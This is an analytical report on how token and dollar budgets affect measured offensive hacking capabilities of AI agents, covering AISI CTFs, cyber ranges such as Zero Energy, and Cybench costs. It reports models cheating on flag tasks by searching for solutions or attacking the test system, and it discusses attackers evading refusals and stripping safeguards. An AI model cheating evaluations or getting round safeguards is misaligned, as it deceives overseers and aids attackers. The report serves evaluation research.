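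AISI also reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite. An average curve can therefore rise from one model to the next even when the newer model is worse at some attacks.

A larger budget can also raise an agent's success rate without extending its skills very far. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), a test of whether models can break cryptographic schemes, gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 two hours per task and then sixteen. On the first tier of tasks, its successes rose from 42 to 47 out of 49. The study attributes the improvement to having time to build and run attacks, and found no new skill in cryptanalysis. The agent also broke nine more schemes at full strength, mostly by exploiting programming mistakes. Such mistakes may be just as harmful to a victim as flaws in the schemes themselves, but the results suggest that even larger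 budgets will stop helping when a task requires an idea the agent doesn't have.

### How the cap changes a time horizon

AISI calculates time horizons from success rates, so a token cap that lowers success rates also shortens the horizon. In its July 2026 work, AISI estimated 80% horizons on its CTFs at several token budgets. For one recent model, the horizon rose from about 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours at 50 million. For the most capable models at the time, it rose from about 2 hours to 14.

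The token cap also changes how fast the technology appears to improve. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* gives the horizon's doubling time as 40 to 50 days at the higher budget and 67 to 91 days at the lower. In six months, the horizon would grow about fivefold if it doubled every 80 days and about twelvefold if it doubled every 50.

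The trend became steeper because the extra tokens lengthened newer models' horizons by a larger factor. If the factor had been the same for every model, the whole trend would have moved upwards without becoming steeper. A fixed low cap therefore understates both each model's horizon and the progress from one model to the next, which weakens the case for using such a cap to track trends.

Lyptus Research, an AI safety organisation, worked with ten professional security experts and found a similar effect on a separate set of 291 tasks. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when Lyptus increased the budget from 2 million to 10 million tokens. Because these are 50% horizons, they can't be compared directly with AISI's figures, but they show that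 the effect is not limited to AISI's tasks.

The 14-hour estimate is less certain than the direction of the change. AISI's longest CTF takes a human 12 hours, so the estimate is longer than any task in the suite, and only six tasks take 8 hours or more. In May 2026, AISI could not yet calculate a horizon without the usual cap. The later 14-hour estimate comes from fitting an S-shaped curve of success against task length, with a penalty on extreme fits. This penalty can produce a finite estimate even when a model hardly ever fails, so the result may depend on the penalty as well as the data. The safest interpretation is that the best models' horizon at 50 million tokens is at least near the limit of what the suite can measure.

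The human completion times are another weak point, because AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Few people have attempted the six longest tasks, which matter most when estimating a time horizon of many hours.

### Why longer tasks need larger budgets

AISI explains the effect of the cap by comparing the tokens an agent uses on a task with the time a skilled person would need. It did this for 78 of its own CTFs and 211 of METR's software tasks, taking the successful run by any agent that used the fewest tokens. The data follow a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on one that takes an hour, and billions on one that takes a week.

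Those examples fit best if *H*, the human time, rises with *B*, the tokens needed, as

*H* ∝ *B*ᵃ, with *a* between 0.7 and 1.0.

On that reading, a budget 20 times larger should bring tasks 8 to 20 times longer within range. AISI's measured horizons grew six- or sevenfold, slightly less than predicted. Lyptus's fivefold budget increase should have extended the horizon by a factor of 3.1 to 5, and it grew by a factor of 3.4. The agreement is encouraging but loose, because the power law describes the cheapest success on each task, while a horizon requires success in 50% or 80% of runs.

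The power law may also explain why success rises with the logarithm of tokens. If a suite contains about as many tasks that take people one to two hours as tasks that take two to four, and so on, each doubling of the budget brings a similar number of new tasks within the agent's reach. The slope therefore depends partly on which tasks the evaluator chose. On a suite with no long tasks, the success rate would level off at a modest budget because the agent had run out of tasks to solve, and readers could mistake this for a limit of the model.

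AISI warns that individual tasks vary widely around the trend. In its tests, Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest CTFs in every run within 2.5 million tokens, although by the rule of thumb, eight hours of work should take well over that. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did the same on five of the six and needed a larger budget for the last. The power law is therefore useful for estimating how a cap will affect results on a whole suite, but it is a poor way to set the budget for one task, particularly with the newest models.

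### One long run or several shorter ones

The curves so far show the results of serial spending. McFadyen and colleagues tested parallel spending on the five main benchmarks by splitting a fixed total among one, two, five or ten runs and counting a task as solved if any run solved it. They did not apply this analysis to the CTFs or The Last Ones.

| Benchmark | One run with the whole budget | Ten runs with a tenth each | Total budget at which ten runs overtake one |
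|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9M to 10M tokens |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23M to 30M tokens |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5M to 10M tokens |
| HLE | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 tokens |
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 tokens |

The first two columns of results are averages across models at the full cap. Splitting the budget helped most on HLE and HealthBench, where the agent only has to answer a question. On the other three, the agent works step by step in a computer environment, and ten short runs scored lower than one long run until each short run had about a million tokens. HealthBench also shows that a flat curve for a single run can be misleading, because fresh attempts raised the score by 28 points.

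Newer models gained less from splitting the token budget into shorter runs. On FrontierMath, the three newest models did better with one long run than with ten short ones. McFadyen and colleagues infer that newer models get more out of a long run, so fresh starts add less.

*When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) complicates that picture with newer agents and longer runs. The researchers gave four agents up to 100 million tokens on 14 open-ended problems, such as packing shapes or speeding up a program, where a solution can always be improved. They compared solutions in pairs and converted the results to Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

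Independent attempts provide an exact benchmark on the Elo scale. If one group contains *n* attempts and another *m*, all equally likely to be the best, the odds that the best one comes from the first group are *n* to *m*, so making ten times as many attempts adds 400 points. An agent that gains more than 400 points from a tenfold token budget is building on its earlier work, while one that gains less would do better to use the extra tokens for new attempts.

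The agents often beat this rate at first. After a few rounds of compaction, they gained no faster than independent attempts would, and by the largest budgets all four had fallen below the line. On one packing problem, Liu and colleagues divided 100 million tokens among three sessions. This scored 264 points higher than one long session and 355 points higher than ten short ones, so it would win about 82% and 89% of comparisons against them, respectively.

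Those figures don't transfer directly to hacking, because a flag is either captured or not. They do show that one long run may be an inefficient way to use 50 million tokens. If it is, AISI's CTF curves understate what an attacker could achieve for the same money. But long runs may be better for the tasks that AISI's agents solved only after 10 million tokens, since several shorter runs might never solve them. AISI could settle much of this without new runs by using its logs of five attempts at each CTF to compare one run of 50 million tokens with five of 10 million.

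### Does it matter that the agent is told when it has succeeded?

In the CTF runs that McFadyen and colleagues used, the agent was told whether it had completed the task, but it received no hints about partial progress. A real attacker's agent gets no confirmation of success. Telling the agent whether it has succeeded could make large budgets look more useful than they are, because an agent that would otherwise have settled for a wrong answer keeps working.

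The main experiment measured how much feedback on correctness matters outside hacking. In one condition, the agent learned whether each answer was right, and the run ended at the first correct one. In the other, it learned only that its answer had been saved. On HLE, repeated submission added 25.2 percentage points with feedback and 9.3 without. On TerminalBench, probably the closest of the five benchmarks to hacking, it added 12.4 points with feedback and 8.4 without. The study found no significant effect of feedback on whether a TerminalBench run eventually succeeded.

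Even the condition without feedback used lenient scoring, because it credited correct answers that the agent later abandoned. Solve rates fell on most benchmarks when McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission.

McFadyen and colleagues reply that feedback is most realistic where something outside the model can already check the work, for example by running a program. AISI gives the example of testing an exploit, a check the agent can make itself. This is a good answer for much of hacking, because the agent can see that a step worked if a stolen password opens an account or a malicious request returns a protected file. A flag is also hard to guess, so submitting repeatedly is little help to an agent that hasn't found it.

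The reply is much weaker when success includes staying unnoticed. An agent can confirm that it has entered a machine but usually can't confirm that no one saw it. AISI's undefended ranges don't penalize agents for setting off alerts, so a noisy intrusion scores as well as a quiet one. This matters more with large budgets, because an agent that keeps probing for hundreds of steps gives a defender many more chances to notice it. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also calls for tests with active defenders, but its reason is that models may soon solve nearly everything in CTFs and undefended networks.

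It also fails when the agent can't tell whether there is anything to find. Every CTF contains a flaw and a flag, so an agent told that the task is incomplete knows that further work could succeed. Real software may have no flaw that the agent can exploit, and a failed test could mean either that the exploit is bad or that the target is sound. An attacker would spend part of the budget on targets that the agent never breaks into, and a curve measured only on solvable tasks leaves out that spending.

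An agent can capture a flag without breaking into the target in the intended way. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat on flag-based hacking tasks, for instance by searching the internet for solutions or attacking the system that ran the test. AISI reviews transcripts by hand and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating has affected its published results. Longer runs are harder to review and give the agent more time to look for a shortcut, so late successes deserve particular scrutiny.

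The direct test would repeat a sample of the CTFs without telling the agent whether it had succeeded, and count only the flag it had when it chose to stop. McFadyen and colleagues could not make that comparison because AISI had collected its hacking data only from runs that gave the agent this feedback.

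## Simulated network attacks: The Last Ones and Zero Energy

A CTF run is scored on whether the agent captures the flag. On a cyber range, evaluators can also count how many steps of the attack the agent completed, so they can measure progress even when no run completes the whole attack. AISI's curves for network attacks plot this count against tokens. Until April 2026, no model had finished either of AISI's two ranges, so a curve of completed attacks would have stayed at zero.

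In The Last Ones, the agent works from reconnaissance of a company's network to full control of it. The other range, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system with some ordinary IT sections. The agent starts with access to the network, and AISI allows up to 100 million tokens per run, double the cap on its CTFs.

### Steps completed against tokens

AISI's April 2026 chart shows the average number of steps that nine models completed on The Last Ones at each level of token spend. According to AISI, models kept making progress across the budgets tested, and Mythos Preview would probably have improved beyond 100 million tokens. But McFadyen and colleagues found that some models leveled off before the cap. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* describes a May version of the chart, in which OpenAI's older GPT-4o levels off early while the newest models climb steeply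 after the first million tokens.

The right-hand side of the April chart rests on less evidence than the left, because AISI made fewer long runs.

| Models | Runs behind the curve up to 10M tokens | Runs behind the curve from 10M to 100M |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | 10 | 10 |
| Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex, Sonnet 4.5 | 15 | 5 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 10 | 5 |
| Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4o | 10 | 0 |

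For the four models in the middle rows, the average beyond 10 million tokens covers only five runs. Suppose 15 runs had completed an average of 8 steps at that point, and the five that continued had averaged 10. The curve would jump by two steps although no agent had made any further progress. A careful reader will notice the dashed line AISI draws there, but plotting the same five runs on both sides of the line would remove the jump. GPT-4o's early plateau in the bottom row doesn't show what it would have achieved with another 90 million tokens, although a model that old would probably have gained little from them.

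### Average progress and the chance of finishing

In its first test, Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of its ten runs, and Opus 4.6 never finished it. The average number of steps completed understates this difference. Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps, a little over a third more than the 16 averaged by Opus 4.6, the next best model.

The two measures differ because an average gives as much credit for an early step as for the last one. If *K* is the number of steps an agent completes in a run, then

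mean of *K* = P(*K* ≥ 1) + P(*K* ≥ 2) + … + P(*K* ≥ 32),

and the chance of finishing is only the final term. An average of 16 steps could come from an agent that always gets stuck after step 16 and never finishes. It could also come from an agent that fails at the first step in half its runs and completes the whole attack in the other half. So an average of 16 is compatible with any chance of finishing from 0% to 50%, and an average of 22 with anything up to 69%.

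Mythos Preview's published average of 22 steps over ten runs gives a total of about 220 steps. The three finished runs account for 96 of these, so the other seven averaged about 18, only two more than Opus 4.6. The three finished runs therefore account for around four fifths of the gap between the two models' averages.

A simple model shows why the chance of finishing can rise so much faster than the average number of steps completed. Suppose an agent completes each step with the same probability *q*, and its run ends at the first step it fails. It finishes all 32 steps with probability *q*³² and completes *q*(1 − *q*³²)/(1 − *q*) steps on average.

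| Chance of completing each step (invented) | Average steps completed | Chance of finishing all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 98% | 23.3 | 52% |
| 99% | 27.2 | 73% |

Raising the success rate per step from 90% to 95% less than doubles the average number of steps completed, but it makes the agent more than five times as likely to finish the attack. A reader who tracked only the average would see steady progress and could miss the point at which the agent became dangerous.

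The actual steps vary in difficulty. Under the simple model, an agent that averages 16 steps would finish about 21% of its runs and have only a 9% chance of failing all ten. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and failed all ten, which is weak evidence that its runs tended to end at the same few difficult steps. Cooling Tower gave a clearer example in April. Mythos Preview failed to complete it, but AISI points out that the model got stuck in the IT sections, so the result does not show that it is bad at attacking industrial equipment. An early obstacle, like a token cap, prevents a run from showing what the agent could have done later.

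Counting steps is still useful because it let AISI rank models and see the effect of larger budgets when the cost per finished attack was infinite for all of them. Partial progress may also have value to an attacker who finds something worth stealing halfway through, or who has a skilled person to take over when the agent gets stuck. But nobody can work out the cost of a full takeover from an average number of steps, so a report on a range needs both the average and the number of runs that finished.

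### The first finished attacks

Within about a month of Mythos Preview's first three successes, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also finished The Last Ones, and a later version of Mythos Preview had finished both ranges. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts. AISI's post later in May reported three of ten, without explaining the difference.

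| Model | Range | Finished runs | Tokens per finished attack, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 333M |
| GPT-5.5, as first reported | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 | 500M |
| GPT-5.5, as reported in May | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 333M |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 167M |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 333M |

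The last column applies Irregular's metric to tokens. It assumes all ten runs used the full 100 million tokens, so the true figures are lower if the agent stopped when it finished. For these results, AISI doesn't report how many tokens each run used or a cost in dollars.

Ten runs are too few to measure small differences reliably. If the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview had the same true success rate on The Last Ones, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as three successes against six about 37% of the time. The newer checkpoint also finished Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, and this strengthens the case for a real improvement. AISI concludes that later versions of the same model can change its estimate of what the best systems can do. Reports of cost should therefore identify the checkpoint as well as the model.

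By then The Last Ones was becoming too easy to show differences between the strongest models. AISI had warned in April that ranges without defences would stop showing these differences, and it began building harder ranges.

### Zero Energy

AISI published the results from its hardest range, Zero Energy, on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The range simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the security design. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections, and software on its machines automatically blocks suspicious activity. The agent had to gain administrative control of the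 Windows systems in the research section.

The designers of The Last Ones planted a route to the target, but Zero Energy has no planted route, so the agent had to find a weakness that AISI had not put there. According to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, the NCSC's review did not find a complete route to the target. AISI expected no public model to solve Zero Energy in 2026.

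| Model | Successes | Median cost per run | Median time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | $168 | 15.4 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | $429 | 42.6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | not reported | not reported |

All three models come from OpenAI. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Leaving that run out of the success rate is fair, because the fault had nothing to do with how the attack was going. Leaving it out may make the cost look slightly too low, since a random fault is more likely to hit a long run than a short one.

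The success rates don't distinguish the two Astra models. Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true rate as low as 78%, and eleven in eleven with one as low as 76%. But GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost about 40% as much as its predecessor's and took about 36% as long, a change that success rates alone would not show.

Comparing costs can therefore keep a range useful after the best models solve it every time. But cost is a narrower measure than success because it compares models only on attacks that both can complete. A lower cost can also come from using either fewer tokens or cheaper ones. Help Net Security's account doesn't show which applies to the newer model, because it gives a token count only for GPT-6.2 Astra, a median of 73.1 million. The newer model's shorter running time suggests that it did less work, although a model can also finish sooner by producing text faster.

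### Reading a curve from the medians

When every run succeeds, the median cost is the point at which the success-versus-spend curve reaches 50%. Half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs had succeeded by $168, and half of GPT-6 Astra's by $429. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. If that was also its cheapest run, its curve reaches 8% (one run in twelve) at about $50.

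These few points show how much a cap on spending or tokens would have changed the headline result. With a limit of $50 per run, AISI would have reported that GPT-6.2 Astra rarely solved its hardest range. With a limit of $168, it would have reported success in half the runs. AISI's CTF limit of 50 million tokens would have cut off more than half the runs, because the median run needed 73.1 million.

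An attacker should also expect to pay more than the $50 run suggests. If only one run in twelve succeeds by $50, an attacker who abandons every run at that point will spend about $600 per success. Letting the agent continue gives an even chance of success by $168. The best policy here is therefore to let runs continue, whereas in Irregular's network challenge it was to stop early, because most of the money there went on long runs that failed.

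Expected cost per success depends on the mean cost of a run, but the published reports give medians. Such costs often have a long upper tail, so the mean may be well above $168. The medians are also uncertain, since a 95% confidence interval for a median of twelve runs spans roughly the third to the tenth cheapest run. Publishing the cost of all 23 successful runs would settle both points and let readers draw the whole curve.

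Diario TI reports that the costs use OpenAI's public prices. Dividing the median cost by the median token count gives about $2.30 per million tokens. At that rate, a full run of 100 million tokens on The Last Ones would cost about $230. This is only a rough guide, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had their own prices.

### What a run of failures establishes

GPT-5.6 Sol was OpenAI's model of July 2026, and AISI tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra on 10 to 13 November, shortly before its release. OpenAI's models went from never solving Zero Energy to solving it every time, for about the price of a hotel room, in about four months.

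How surprising this should be depends on how much AISI spent on GPT-5.6 Sol before stopping it. Help Net Security, which quotes the technical report, doesn't give that amount or the number of attempts. Suppose there were twelve attempts and all failed. The true success rate could then be as high as 22%. The table of successes would look the same whether AISI had stopped each run at $500 or at $50, but the cost per success would differ. With a $500 limit, it would probably be at least $2,300, and GPT-6.2 Astra would be a very large improvement. With a $50 limit, it could be as low as about $230, less than GPT-6 Astra's median.

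There is some evidence that the newer models gained new abilities and did not simply have larger budgets. AISI saw both Astra models form hypotheses, design experiments to test them, and build or repair their own tools, which it had not seen on any earlier range. However, the earlier ranges had planted routes, so agents had less need to do original research, and the new behaviour may be partly due to the demands of the new range.

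A curve that stays at zero has no slope to extrapolate, so even testing GPT-5.6 Sol with a generous budget might not have helped anyone predict how its successors would perform. On The Last Ones, the step count showed progress before any model finished the attack. Opus 4.6 was already getting halfway through when Mythos Preview became the first to finish. A similar count is harder to make on Zero Energy, because evaluators can't list in advance the steps of a route that nobody designed. They could still record which systems an agent had taken over and how much it had spent to do so, which would help distinguish an agent that was close to the goal from one that never got started.

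AISI's forecast shows the danger of treating a model's failures as evidence of safety. AISI had helped design the range and had years of results from earlier models, yet it expected Zero Energy to remain unsolved beyond 2026. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* reports that models solved it the first time AISI used it. A safety case that relies on a model's failure at a given budget should therefore expire quickly, perhaps when the developer releases its next model.

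### What the $168 includes

The price covers the model's tokens for an attack on this network, and several features of the test made that attack cheaper than a real one would be. A router configuration error let the models reach internal systems from the start, which AISI had not planned, although they still had no login credentials. A real attacker without that access would also have to pay to get in, and would sometimes fail.

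AISI had also disabled the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public models. An attacker using the public version would have to spend money and effort getting around refusals and monitoring. Attackers may soon be able to avoid this by downloading a model and removing its safeguards, though they would have to pay for the hardware to run it. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, expects downloadable models to have similar abilities during 2027, based on AISI's estimate that they are four to six months behind.

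Automatic protection was running, but no person or AI system was watching the network or responding to alerts. The median run took 15.4 hours with the newer model and 42.6 with the older one, which would give a security team a long time to notice the agent and shut it out. The newer model's speed might therefore matter more to an attacker than the $261 it saves. Haigh cautions that the test does not show that a model could evade a capable security team.

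Other differences would also affect the cost of an attack. AISI had switched off one of Windows' protections for technical reasons, and the machines lacked the security updates released since September. The network was small, had no real users, and used none of the cloud services that most organisations rely on. A larger network would give the agent more to search, but old and neglected systems might give it easier ways in, so attacking a real network could cost either more or less.

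AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", and notes that a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human guiding the agent could improve the results. This is a reasonable description of what the models can do on Zero Energy, where an attacker with better tools might pay less than $168. But an attacker might pay more than $168 to break into a company with the same defences and a security team on duty, because the test left out some of the costs and most of the opposition.

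AISI plans to correct the router error and test the next version from one starting point outside the network and one inside. If AISI reports the cost from each, the difference will show how much an agent has to spend to get in.

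## Cybench scored in dollars

AISI caps its runs in tokens, but Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) used dollars in a July study of security agents. For hacking, they chose Cybench, a public collection of 40 CTFs from professional-level contests that Zhang, Perry and colleagues introduced in *Cybench* (2024). They ran 39 of the challenges three times each, for 117 attempts per model, and stopped most models' attempts at $2.10. They then replayed some of the logs, counting an attempt as failed once its spending passed $0.80.

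| Model | Cap per attempt | Solved | Published cost per solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $2.10 | 94.1% | $1.16 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | $2.10 | 86.4% | $1.45 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash (replayed) | $0.80 | 76.1% | $1.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.10 | 76.2% | $3.18 |

The published prices can't be expected cost per success as Irregular defines it. Opus 4.8 succeeded in 89 of 117 attempts. At $3.18 each, those successes would have cost $283, but 117 attempts capped at $2.10 can cost at most about $246. The prices make sense if Kassianik and colleagues divided the cost of all three rounds by the average number of challenges solved per round, as they did in the defensive half of the study. Irregular's metric would then be a third of the published figure, about $0.39 for GPT-5.5 and $1.06 for Opus 4.8. The models would keep the same order, but comparing the published prices directly with Irregular's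 would overstate these models' cost per success by a factor of three.

DeepSeek is a Chinese developer known for low prices, but at the same cap its v4 Flash model cost more per solve than GPT-5.5 because it used so many of its cheap tokens. Most models made nearly all their solves within about 50 tool calls, while v4 Flash was still solving challenges after 800.

### Replaying the logs at $0.80

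The replay compares each model with itself on the same attempts, so luck in the choice of attempts can't explain a gain. The figures differ slightly from those above because of rounding and because the Opus 4.8 logs come from a separate June run.

| Model | Solved within $0.80 | Solved by the original cap | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 2.6 (0 to 6.0) |
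| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 18.8 (10.3 to 29.1) |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | 10.3 (4.3 to 17.1) |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 43.9% | 43.9% | 0 (0 to 0) |

With a cap of $0.80, Opus 4.8 would have appeared to solve little more than half of Cybench. Even the score at $2.10 probably understates the model's ability, since Anthropic reported a 100% success rate for the older Opus 4.6, with 30 trials per challenge.

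For v4 Flash, the higher cap added 12 successes to the first 89. The published prices imply that these 12 cost about four and a half times as much per success as the first 89. AISI expects cost per success to fall and then rise, and the 12 added successes are in the rising part.

The zero for DeepSeek v4 Pro has a different cause. Kassianik and colleagues stopped that model at $0.75, so no attempt could have succeeded between $0.80 and a higher cap. The calculation could only have given an interval of 0 to 0, which could be mistaken for a precise finding that more money doesn't help. They warn about this in the text, but a blank cell would have been safer because tables often circulate without the text.

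### Tokens, dollars, GPU-hours or minutes

The unit can matter as much as the cap. Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), a test of finding and patching bugs in open-source software, lists cost, tokens and time for 48 models. These five have almost the same accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy | Cost per test | Tokens per test | Time per test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.3% | $3.05 | 4.3M | 10m 47s |
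| GPT-6 Luna | 76.3% | $0.13 | 6.4M | 15m 50s |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 75.5% | $1.25 | 19.5M | 32m 39s |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 75.4% | $0.05 | 5.3M | 28m 22s |
| Kimi K3 | 75.2% | $2.13 | 4.7M | 30m 44s |

GPT-5.6 Sol used the fewest tokens and finished first, but it cost about 60 times as much as MiMo V2.6 Flash. Claude Haiku 5.5 used four and a half times as many tokens as GPT-5.6 Sol but cost less than half as much.

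Price changes don't affect a token count, but it is less reliable for comparing models, because developers split text into tokens in different ways. Anthropic changed its method with Opus 4.7. In *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer*, Summerville analysed over a million requests made through OpenRouter, a service offering many developers' models, and estimated that the new method produces 32% to 45% more tokens for equivalent text. On long prompts the increase was about a third, so a fixed token cap gives Opus 4.7 about a quarter less text to work with than Opus 4.6. Models also differ in how much computation they use per token. DeepSeek V4 Flash uses 13 billion of its 284 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) for each token, according to Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4 Flash*. A model that used 130 billion would need roughly ten times the computation for the same token count.

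GPU-hours measure how long the attack occupies the specialised chips that run the model. They suit an attacker who downloads a model and runs it on rented or stolen machines, since that attacker doesn't pay the developer's prices. But outsiders can't measure GPU-hours for closed models, and the figure depends on the type of chip and how many other requests the chip is handling at once.

Elapsed time matters when a defender might notice the attack and respond, but it is a poor measure of total effort because an attacker can make many attempts at once. DeepSeek's interface accepts up to 2,500 simultaneous requests to v4 Flash, so a hundred attempts could take little longer than one while costing a hundred times as much.

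Dollars are the only one of the four units in which an evaluator can add the cost of tools and labour to the cost of the model. But the total also depends on factors unrelated to the agent's skill.

### How the same work gets different prices

The model bill for an attempt has three parts:

cost = *p*₁*n*₁ + *p*₂*n*₂ + *p*₃*n*₃,

where *n*₁ is the number of input tokens the provider had cached, *n*₂ the other input tokens, *n*₃ the output tokens, and each *p* the price per token. Caching means that the provider stores its processing of text it has already read, and charges less when a later request begins with exactly the same text. The discount is large for agents, which reread their history at every step. Before August 2026, DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* listed v4 Flash at $0.0028 per million cached input tokens, $0.14 for other input and $0.28 for output.

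Suppose an agent reads 5 million tokens at those prices, 95% of them from the cache, and writes 50,000. The attempt costs about $0.06, but would cost $0.71 without caching. Under an $0.80 cap, an agent with caching could do nearly 13 times this much work, while an agent without it would already be close to the limit. A caching fault therefore lowers the success rate as well as raising the cost when an evaluator caps spending in dollars.

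*Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026) found that caching cut the bills of web research agents by 41% to 80%. Most of the saving came from the 10,000 tokens of fixed instructions the agents began with, so the effect on a hacking agent could be quite different. Caching faults are also easy to miss. *Silent and Costly* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied 120 of them in ten popular agent programs and found that 108 produced no error message. Some programs put the current time near the start of the instructions, so the text changed on every request and the cache could not match it. In 23 cases caching worked but the program misreported its token use. Evaluators who cap spending should therefore check their logs against the provider's bill.

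Prices can also change within weeks. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek to make permanent 75% price cut on flagship V4‑Pro AI model* (2026) reported the cut in May. *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (Rai, 2026) reported that, less than three months later, the company raised V4 Pro's output price from $0.87 to $3.96 per million tokens at peak hours. That is more than it charged before the cut.

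Kassianik and colleagues tested v4 Flash in May. On DeepSeek's new price list, the same tokens would cost 1.6 to 2.5 times as much off-peak and 3.1 to 5 times as much at peak hours, depending on the mix of cached input, other input and output. If the study used DeepSeek's own prices, v4 Flash's cost per solve under the $0.80 cap would rise from $1.03 to at least $1.62. The model was cheaper per solve than GPT-5.5 ($1.16) in the original table, but a month after the study appeared it would have been more expensive.

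A downloadable model has no single price even on a given day, because any company can sell access to it. Merge's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* compares nine providers of a later version, whose peak output prices range from $0.42 to $1.20 per million tokens. Doubleword charges half its usual rate for v4 Flash if the customer will wait up to 24 hours for a reply. A hacking agent needs each reply before it can choose its next command, so that discount is useless to it, and the lowest advertised price can be one that no attacker could use.

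A dollar curve therefore needs a date, a provider and a price list, and preferably the three token counts for every attempt, so that anyone can recalculate it when prices change. Multiplying the whole axis by one number would give the wrong curve, because the change in an attempt's cost depends on its share of cached input, and some attempts will cross the cap.

The Cybench caps also cover only payments for the model, not servers, tools or human time. These omitted costs are large compared with the model bill. Having someone paid $60 an hour spend one minute checking each success would add $1, more than tripling GPT-5.5's $0.39.

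### When refusals look like savings

GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest cost per solve in the study, at $0.42. It refused 106 of its 117 attempts (90.6%) and solved the other 11 (9.4%). A refusal uses few tokens, so those 106 failures added almost nothing to the model's total cost.

The model's 11 successes cover at most 11 of the 39 challenges, so $0.42 per success doesn't show what an attacker would spend to solve the other 28 or more. It would be a fair estimate if the model refused at random, because an attacker could keep asking until it agreed, but three refusals on a challenge are no evidence that a fourth request would work. A cost per success calculated over a whole benchmark covers only the tasks the model solved, which can produce odd comparisons. Claude Fable 5 has no finite cost per success because its provider's filter blocked all 117 attempts, while a model that refused slightly less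 often has the lowest cost in the study.

After OpenAI approved Kassianik and colleagues for its Trusted Verification programme, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 87.2% of attempts. The researchers do not attribute the whole change to this approval, because the date and the provider's systems may also have differed. Their caution is supported by the results for the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna, which fell from 79.5% to 72.6% between the same two rounds.

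Other evaluations have the same problem. Vals AI counts refusals as failures and ranks GPT-6 Astra 45th out of 48, with 41.1% accuracy and an average of about four minutes per test. With OpenAI's safeguards disabled, the same model solved AISI's hardest range in every valid run, so refusals are the most likely explanation for its low rank. When Notebookcheck tested models on a deliberately vulnerable Android app, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused nearly every time. Its median run used 9,000 tokens, compared with more than 100,000 for every other model.

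Reports should list refusals in a separate column and compare prices only on tasks that all the models attempted. Refusals belong in the score only if the attacker would have to get past them.

### A defensive task with the same caps

Kassianik and colleagues also tested agents on Splunk's BOTS v1, an exercise in which investigators search a company's logs for traces of an attack. It has 31 scored questions, and models again had three attempts at each. When they doubled v4 Flash's cap from $2.10 to $4.20, its score rose from 73.0% to 73.9%, with a 95% interval for the change of −4.9 to +6.9 points. They conclude that investigation depends more on disciplined use of tools than on budget.

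The doubled cap is weak support for that conclusion, because the agent didn't spend more. The 93 attempts cost $43.50 in total under the lower cap and $39.29 under the higher one, less than $0.50 per attempt in both cases, so most must have ended long before either cap. A separate limit of 250 messages cut off 14 attempts in the $4.20 run, and some of those might have used the extra money. As with SWE-Bench Pro, the flat result shows only that the agent rarely used a larger allowance.

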